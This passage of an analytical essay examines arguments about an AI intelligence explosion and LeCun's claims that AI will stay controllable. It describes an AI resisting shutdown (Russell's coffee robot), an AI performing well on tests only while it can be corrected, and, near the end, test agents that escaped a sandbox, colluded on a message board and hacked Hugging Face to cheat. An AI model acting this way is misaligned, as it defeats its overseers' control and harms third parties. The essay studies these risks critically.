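Public rankings also omit most unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a reply from the safety side, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that public models alone can support the argument that progress took a single step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. He considers that argument untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A company could therefore use a stronger model for its own research while its public products stay level with its competitors'.

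Outsiders have one good check on that possibility. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reviewed scores for unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Public models alone gave no clear sign of this large acceleration. But it is far below the tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' calculation, so Anthropic was not hiding an explosion that had already happened.

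Sacks's claim about a balance of power depends on his claim about speed. A three-month lead means little while AI improves steadily, but it could mean a great deal if several years of progress fit into those three months. Chan and colleagues point out that states and companies can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. They also mention reasons power might stay distributed, including the quick spread of technology to rivals and advances in fields where defence is easier than attack.

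### Hotz on physical delay

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, Hotz (writing as geohot, 2026) attacks a policy plan by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He says he once believed in recursive self-improvement and a fast takeoff, after reading Yudkowsky, but changed his mind when he started making things. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. He describes suppliers sending the wrong part, chips warping in the soldering oven, and a product failing after 20 minutes for no obvious reason. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks. Making a chip takes three months, and he argues that cleverer people would hardly shorten this because people are "barely in the loop" while it is made.

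One argument is that the work AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole process can go. If developing a product takes six months, and five of those go on manufacturing, shipping and testing, then development would still take five months with infinitely fast engineers, making it 1.2 times as fast.

Hotz is persuasive about hardware, and Chan and colleagues agree that better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore focus on an explosion that needs only software and runs on chips that companies already own, which avoids the three-month wait for a new chip. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens per day. In tests, models used roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, the length of a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if AI reaches expert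 level and costs no more to run than it does now. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

AI systems doing AI research would need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. How much this would limit them depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. In Chan and colleagues' summary of Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far they can rely on this.

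Software development also faces a delay like Hotz's three-month wait, because training a frontier model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the third takes 2.6, and the ninth takes about two weeks. By the third doubling, progress would therefore be faster than a three-month training run allows. Developers could respond by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by making training itself more efficient. Chan and colleagues consider both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go. Hotz's objection may therefore apply to software too, although his examples come from hardware.

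His argument against the fifth premise is broader. "You cannot take over the world with tokens," he writes, and no token, however good, can turn lead into gold. He thinks intelligence is currently the bottleneck for only a few things.

Text can't move a brick, but tokens can also be computer commands, payments and instructions to people. Human rulers mostly exercise power by telling other people what to do. Whether AI could do the same depends on who would obey it and what machines it could control. Hotz's stories about late parts don't address either question. He shows that gaining power would take time and effort, but not that it is impossible.

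Physical delay can also work against the defenders. Chan and colleagues give the example of a dangerous virus, which copies itself and spreads unaided, while factories must manufacture a vaccine and nurses must inject it into one person after another. If AI sped up the design of both, the slow physical steps would mostly hold back the vaccine. Still, they accept much of Hotz's point. They say even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general, since experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

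### LeCun on gradual progress

LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that he expected gradual progress toward human-level AI on several separate problems, including memory, reasoning, planning and learning from video. He rejected the idea that it would arrive as a single event in which somebody discovers the secret and switches on a machine. According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, he repeated his doubts in November 2026, after Elon Musk suggested that the singularity had begun and Meta's Alexandr Wang said that AI might soon automate much of scientific research, including AI research.

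Gradual progress is compatible with an explosion, which depends on whether the pace keeps increasing. Even on the r = 1.5 curve, AI never jumps from one level to another, and no single discovery separates the slow years from the fast ones. LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim about bottlenecks. If human-level AI requires several new ideas, and language models can't supply them, then AI doesn't speed up the part of research needed to find them.

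There is some evidence that AI research still depends on people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

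LeCun is also right that fields will probably advance at different speeds, since some results are much easier to check than others. This could give society more time to respond, because AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. But AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so Chan and colleagues expect that companies may automate it before most other work. Slow progress in robotics would do little to delay this automation.

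### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best-known early measurement was evidence against rapid acceleration. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In February, METR (2026) published results from a later trial. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI tended to drop out.

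These trials are clearly designed, but they cover ordinary programming with tools that are now old. Figures from inside AI companies are more recent but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues cite another Anthropic measure, in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

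Staff surveys suggest large productivity gains from AI, but safety researchers themselves have criticised these surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold productivity gain while publishing almost nothing about how it had surveyed staff. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026 and found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's earlier research also showed that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

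METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most informative measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

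| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast AECI scores have grown since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

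METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against Hotz's and LeCun's views, at least in the short term.

The strength of these findings is hard to judge. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public figures cover well-specified tasks, and the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Salvaggio points out that the report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing,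 at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company called a higher figure plausible in a fuller, private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

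METR's estimate also surprised some people who worry about an explosion. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations biased the estimate.

### What a doubled pace implies

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

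1. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on software improvements that get more out of it. If computing power grows at its old rate and capabilities improve twice as fast, software must be improving two to three times as fast.
2. Software improvements need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research speeds up by only the square root of the increase in labour. Researchers must then be working about four to nine times as fast.
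3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings the estimate to around ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such reports have often been wrong. The important assumption is the square root in the second step, which means that extra labour always helps, though less and less. Making researchers 100 times faster would speed up research 10 times, and making them 10,000 times faster would speed it up 100 times.

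Under Amdahl's law, if half of research time went on experiments that nobody could speed up, research could never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI became. The software speed-up that Cotra infers would already be at or above that limit. A sceptic who accepts METR's figures must therefore believe either that such experiments take up less than half of research time or that something besides AI explains part of the acceleration.

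Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which faster research improves AI and better AI speeds up research, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. These forecasts need r to be above 1. METR's measurement can't establish that, because companies have recently handed a lot of work to AI, which raises k and speeds up progress even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, say productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

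### Evidence that would distinguish the hypotheses

A longer record would help most, because one year of faster progress at one company could reflect either a one-off gain or an r above 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests for acceleration by fitting capability scores to several shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break and curves that keep bending upwards. A single break would suggest a one-off gain from new methods or tools. If the curve kept bending upwards for several years while computing power grew no faster than before, r would probably be above 1.

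If Hotz or LeCun is right about bottlenecks, AI should take over more and more research tasks while overall progress levels off, because people and computers will spend their time waiting for training runs, experiments or new ideas. On Cotra's view, progress should keep speeding up as AI gives researchers more help. Acceleration at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing would be an especially strong sign of an explosion, since better AI would be the only input left to explain it.

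Sacks's argument would be stronger if companies' best unreleased models also stayed close in capability, and weaker if one company's unreleased models steadily improved faster than its rivals', even if the public models stayed close.

Revenue offers some evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, and the combined growth rate rose simply because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Todd's test for acceleration is whether Anthropic can keep growing at its old rate now that it is much larger.

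AI companies already have some of the most useful evidence. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI workers. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of its bottlenecks, but Anthropic did not allow METR to publish them.

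## Why LeCun expects smarter machines to stay under human control

LeCun expects machines to surpass people one day, so the weakness of language models can't be his only reason for not fearing a takeover. He also rejects the fourth premise, that such systems would pursue their own goals and be hard to control. Shibu (2025), in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, reports his prediction that everyone will have a staff of superintelligent assistants and be in charge of them. In a discussion about science with Manyika, LeCun compared the relationship between people and AI to that between a professor and a doctoral student, and said people would still choose the problems even if AI was better at solving them. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, found him just as confident in October 2026.

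LeCun expects smarter machines to stay under human control because he believes that they have no evolved wish to dominate and that engineers can build limits into how machines choose their actions.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the argument about evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, and in animals it came from natural selection, which favoured whatever helped them survive and reproduce. Our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain social rank, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to.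 AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

The essay supports this with examples of intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight over mates, which LeCun and Zador take as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

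LeCun has hardly changed this argument since. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he added that the most intelligent people mostly don't want to be leaders. In February 2026, he told an audience near Delhi that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). Machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired that desire into them, he said, and "of course, we won't do that."

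Most safety advocates, like LeCun, separate intelligence from goals, an idea that Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a harmful one. LeCun's argument is a good answer to people who think a machine will crave power simply because it is intelligent, but most safety advocates don't think that. Male orangutans also complicate his argument, because they live alone and have no hierarchy to climb, yet still fight when a rival stands between them and a mate.

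The argument also fits today's language models less well than the systems LeCun wants to build. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive, win and outwit one another, so a model could pick up such behaviour without natural selection. Engineers would write the objectives of LeCun's proposed systems.

### The coffee robot

The standard objection to LeCun is instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal, such as having money, is useful because it helps to achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same few instrumental goals are useful for very different final goals. These include staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing anyone from changing the final goal. If the claim is right, a machine could seek power without any wish to dominate.

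LeCun shared his essay online the day it appeared, and several well-known researchers argued about this objection in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Elliot Olds, a reader, began by saying that an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it would then stop making money. Olds had never seen LeCun address this point directly.

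Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then offered a toy example. He used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that change its situation, and some situations bring rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

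Let the coffee be worth 1 and let p be the probability that the person switches the robot off. Then

expected reward without pressing the button = 1 − p

expected reward after pressing the button = 1

Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. Russell stressed that the example includes no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He called the result a simple mathematical observation.

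Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers.

1. The robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off.
2. Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would keep a way of adding new terms to the objective when something unforeseen went wrong, much as education and laws do for people.
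4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus has far less intelligence than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine with similar computing power, built only to stop the first, would win every time because specialised machines beat general ones.

In Russell's example, the second answer amounts to designers adding a penalty h for harming the person. Pressing the button then gives the robot 1 − h, so it does better by leaving the button alone whenever h is larger than p. LeCun is right that a simple extra term can remove the behaviour, but the penalty has to suit the task. If success is worth V instead of 1, the robot does better by pressing the button whenever pV is larger than h. A penalty that is ample for coffee could be much too small for a task worth a million times as much.

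The first answer works for a single cup of coffee, but not for a robot that keeps an office supplied with coffee or for Olds's stock trader, because those tasks never end.

Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan in any realistic situation, because people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot would have endless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared attacking people to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural solution.

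Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the example as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador's force field would injure nobody, so a rule against harming people would allow it. The designers would need another rule to protect the off switch.

LeCun compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. A researcher who reviewed the debate beneath the transcript thought he had claimed too much. Orangutans show that an intelligent creature need not seek power, but engineers might not find that kind of mind easy to reproduce. Russell had shown only that seeking power can be optimal, and the reviewer thought the participants should have been discussing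 how probable that is, given what they believed about a machine's likely objectives.

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a powerful robot that did not know a human life matters more than coffee. She added that giving machines human values was still a research problem. Richard Mallah answered that an objective would need too many caveats to write in one at a time, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

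Russell then said that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, such as social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun, who then worked for Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw an ordinary case of a company noticing bad side effects and correcting them. Both descriptions are accurate. Facebook could make the correction because its software had no way to stop the company from changing it. The instrumental convergence argument gives reason to doubt that this would be true of a more capable system.

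Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives, so someone can hold Russell's position without being very pessimistic.

Bengio also thought that AI systems might one day be clever enough to foil attempts to control their objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared these new systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network learns to judge what another produces. Bengio pointed out that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work.

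By the end, LeCun thought everyone could agree that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. He still saw little risk of accidentally building a system with a bad, unchangeable objective and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio was less sure, because more powerful agents are better at exploiting gaps in their objectives and cause more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react.

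### A machine that plans within limits

In 2019, LeCun also objected that nobody knew how to build an autonomous machine that could devise new ways of achieving an objective in the real world. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a design for one. He now calls such systems objective-driven AI. In a Paris talk that Language Log transcribed, he said they would be "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which depend on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is extra training that makes bad answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

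Four parts of the design do most of the work.

- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors.
- The world model, which LeCun hopes to build with JEPA, predicts how possible actions would change that state.
- The cost module gives each predicted state a number, and a higher number is worse.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest cost.

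Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost module has two parts. An intrinsic cost, which training can't alter, measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the machine or a broken rule of behaviour. A trainable critic estimates future intrinsic cost.

In the 2022 design, a broken rule adds to the total cost. LeCun's later description in TIME is stricter, since he says the system "by construction" can't produce an output that violates its guardrails. In mathematical terms, this is a constrained minimisation:

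choose actions a_1, …, a_T to minimise C(s_1, …, s_T)

subject to G_i(s_1, …, s_T) ≤ L_i for every guardrail i

where s_t = W(s_(t−1), a_t)

Here s_0 is the perception module's estimate of the current state, and W is the world model's prediction of the next state. C is the task cost, G_i measures what guardrail i is meant to prevent, and L_i is the highest value of G_i the designers will accept.

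Suppose a household robot has to carry a pot of boiling water from the stove to the table while a toddler plays on the kitchen floor. The task cost is the number of seconds the robot takes, or 600 if it doesn't do the task. Its designers have told it never to harm people, and they express this rule as a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the predicted chance of a burn. These figures are invented.

| Plan | Task cost | Predicted chance of a burn | Allowed? |
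|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 20 | 1 in 50 | No |
| Go round the table | 35 | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Wait until the child leaves | 120 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Leave the pot on the stove | 600 | 0 | Yes |

The robot waits because waiting is the lowest-cost plan within the limit. It will not walk past the child, however much time that would save. The simpler method of adding a penalty to the task cost lacks this advantage. With a penalty of 500 multiplied by the chance of a burn, walking past the child would cost 20 + 10 = 30, less than any other plan. The robot would wait only if the penalty were far larger.

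A rule that a robot must never endanger people is harder to program than it sounds, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the designers set the limit at zero, the robot can only leave the pot of boiling water on the stove, since every other plan carries some risk. LeCun and Zador's essay quotes Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Leaving the pot near a toddler is dangerous too, so the robot might have no permissible plan under that law.

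### Who writes the guardrails

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people claim, because it resembles designing laws for people. But legislators can leave terms such as "reasonable care" loosely defined, because people roughly agree on what they mean and judges settle the difficult cases afterwards. A guardrail has to give the machine an answer before it acts. A burn is fairly easy to define, but a function that recognises manipulation, bad financial advice or a loss of privacy is much harder to write.

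Laws also sometimes fail against powerful organisations, so they are only a partly reassuring model for guardrails. In the 2019 debate, LeCun cited corporations and governments as superhuman entities that society already controls by law. He conceded that this control occasionally fails, and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. Russell cited fossil fuel companies, which he said had anticipated global warming decades ago and outwitted the rest of humanity.

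LeCun has argued that machines will be easier to control than people because we can directly change their objectives. But anyone who has the software can do the same, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes LeCun as a strong advocate of open-source AI. A criminal who downloads an open system could delete or replace its guardrails. Bengio raised a version of this worry in 2019, when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed.

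LeCun's main answer is that good AI systems would stop bad ones. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), he said at the October event in Seoul that AI might eventually favour defenders against cyberattacks, since they usually have more resources and can share information more openly. This may be true, but it is an argument against the fifth premise and doesn't support his claim that AI will be safe by construction.

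His 2019 claim that specialised machines always beat general ones is also doubtful in this case. A chess program can be specialised because the rules of chess limit what its opponent can do. No such rules limit a superintelligence, so a machine that has to stop it from doing anything harmful may need to understand almost as much as the superintelligence does.

### When the world model is wrong

The guardrails apply to predicted states, so they are only as reliable as the predictions. If the world model wrongly predicts that the toddler will sit still, the robot could break its most important rule even though its calculations showed no violation.

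Planning makes this worse, because the actor searches through many plans for the cheapest one that passes. Suppose it considers 500 plans that are quick but dangerous, and the world model mistakes 1% of dangerous plans for safe ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

The actor would then choose one of those plans because it is quicker than the safe ones. A world model that correctly judges 99% of dangerous plans could therefore make the robot choose a dangerous plan about 99% of the time. Real errors wouldn't be independent, and a good designer would add a safety margin, but a low average error rate is not enough to make the robot safe.

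One remedy is to make the machine cautious when it is unsure. Bengio praised Russell's work in 2019 for taking this approach, in which an AI acts conservatively and avoids actions that might hurt people. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. But he was explaining curiosity, and said that a system unsure what an action would do should try it and learn from the result. That is sensible for a robot playing with blocks but dangerous for one holding boiling water, so the designers would need to specify when the system should experiment and when it should be cautious.

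Researchers have begun to test parts of this idea on AI agents that use computers. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model to predict the risks of an agent's actions before the agent takes them. This improved safety with models of several sizes, and it recognised long-term risks better than guardrails that only react to the current action. Its failures came from poor reasoning by the model or gaps in the written safety policy.

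*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found more mixed results. Giving predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. When predictions limited what an agent could do, the arrangement closest to LeCun's, they sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The agents also cost substantially more to run and could complete fewer tasks. These experiments don't test LeCun's whole design, but they show that checking predicted consequences before acting is a useful safeguard that can fail, so it falls short of safety by construction.

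Better prediction would not solve the whole problem either. Yu's (2026) research review, *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe. A system that predicts well can still observe or remember things wrongly, misjudge a plan or carry it out badly. In the kitchen, a camera might miss a child behind the door, or the robot's grip might slip.

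### When a machine satisfies the wording

Even if every prediction is correct, the kitchen robot might find a plan that isn't in the table, such as shutting the toddler in a cupboard. This takes 30 seconds, a minute and a half less than waiting, and reduces the chance of a burn to almost zero. The designers could add a guardrail against confining people, but they would have to anticipate the problem or learn about it after a robot had confined a child.

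In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies this objection to the 2022 paper. He notes that LeCun suggests building in versions of hunger, pain and curiosity. If a machine is built to avoid a low battery, and people might refuse to recharge it, it can reduce that risk by making sure it never needs their permission. Removing hunger and pain would not be enough, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and curiosity creates similar incentives. So do useful goals such as designing a better solar cell.

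LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. The paper doesn't explain how to program them, so Byrnes guesses that people would score video clips for joy, praise and pain, and engineers would train a neural network to imitate the scores and make it a fixed part of the cost module. A machine could then score very well by keeping people on heroin until they thanked it for more. It might also find strange video textures that fool the network, as researchers can already fool image classifiers. Bengio described much the same problem when he warned about fixed judges in the 2019 debate.

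Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have had another method in mind. LeCun could also reply that the design would include many guardrails, and that any sensible set would forbid drugging people. That would address this example, but Byrnes is mainly concerned about cases nobody has imagined. A capable planner would keep meeting situations unlike those in its training data, partly because it could create them.

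In 2019 LeCun's solution to unforeseen problems was to update the objective. But in his 2022 paper he says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it and cause the machine's behaviour to drift. Each requirement makes sense separately, since guardrails don't really constrain a machine that can rewrite them, but the designers' mistakes will remain if nobody can correct them. Owners could presumably switch the machine off and install a new cost module. However, the machine may then have the same reason to resist as Russell's coffee robot, because it plans to minimise its present cost and may do worse by that measure if people replace the module.

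The designers could add another guardrail requiring that people always be able to switch the machine off. But they would still have to define "able", because a robot could leave the switch working and persuade its owner not to press it.

### The comparison with jet engines

In Seoul, LeCun conceded that building safety checks into the way machines act is not simple, but he regards it as an engineering problem. He usually compares it to building jet engines. He told TIME that fearing the first superintelligence is like imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it first. Airliners actually became safe through decades of careful refinement.

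*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. He accepted that small mistakes might hurt some people, as they have with cars and planes, but said they would not wipe out humanity. 박 reports that LeCun went further in Seoul, calling AI development safer than building jets, given proper safety standards.

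The comparison with jet engines is right about how engineers usually learn. Nobody could have worked out every way a jet engine might fail before one existed, and safety rules written in 1920 would probably have been useless. The comparison also explains why LeCun is not much troubled by the unsolved problems in his 2022 paper. He expects engineers to find and fix them in small, weak systems long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

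But engineers can learn from failures only if people survive them. TIME added an editor's note to the interview, pointing out that thousands of passengers had died in aviation's trial and error. After each crash, there were still plenty of people to investigate it and improve the next plane, but after a successful AI takeover nobody would have the power to correct the mistake. LeCun answers that the early systems won't be strong enough to take over. That requires gradual progress and other machines that can keep a rogue system in check, so his rejection of the fourth premise depends partly on rejecting the third and fifth.

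The speed of AI progress also matters because refinement takes time. If progress became ten times faster, engineers would have two years for the kind of refinement that took aviation twenty. They could use AI to help, but they would still need time to see how each new system behaved in practice.

Engineers must also be able to see the failures. When an engine breaks, it usually loses power or catches fire, and investigators can examine the wreckage. It also runs the same way whether or not anyone is watching. An AI system with a good model of its surroundings might predict that people would modify it after a bad test result. If instrumental convergence holds, behaving well during the test would then help with almost any goal, including ones its designers would never approve. The system could therefore do very well on tests for as long as people had the power to correct it.

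The comparison with 1920 is also dated. In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By late 2026, AI agents were doing long programming tasks on their own. LeCun blamed that year's security incidents involving agents on poor engineering by the companies that used them. Even so, people can now study autonomous systems already in use instead of having to imagine how they might fail.

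## How the 2026 agent incidents and safety tests bear on the tool view

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is much stronger evidence against the tool view's promise of human control than against its idea that AI has no aims of its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events but did not yet know whose model the agents were running on.

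Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had done it. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had been testing their hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. According to OpenAI, the models became "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material to help them cheat.

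In its August technical report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended and as reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests that agents mostly looked for ways to cheat when they couldn't succeed honestly.

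OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Their counts of the agents' motives are therefore rough.

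### LeCun, Jordan and Hinton on the agents' behaviour

LeCun told Forlini, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called the incidents "totally preventable". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who regards superintelligence as a science-fiction term, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the main cause was bad engineering practice. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He accused OpenAI of letting its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraging them.

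The agents' instructions don't fit either account very well. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had told each agent to attack one target through one specific weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

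Jordan is closer to the truth about encouragement, though OpenAI encouraged the agents mostly by accident. It discovered afterwards that its training had sometimes rewarded models for copying hidden answers or getting round technical limits, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on. The agents' instructions were to stay within bounds, but they had learned in training that going outside them could be rewarded. LeCun could say that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, which is more accurate than saying they did what OpenAI asked. But it also means that OpenAI had trained them to do something it didn't want.

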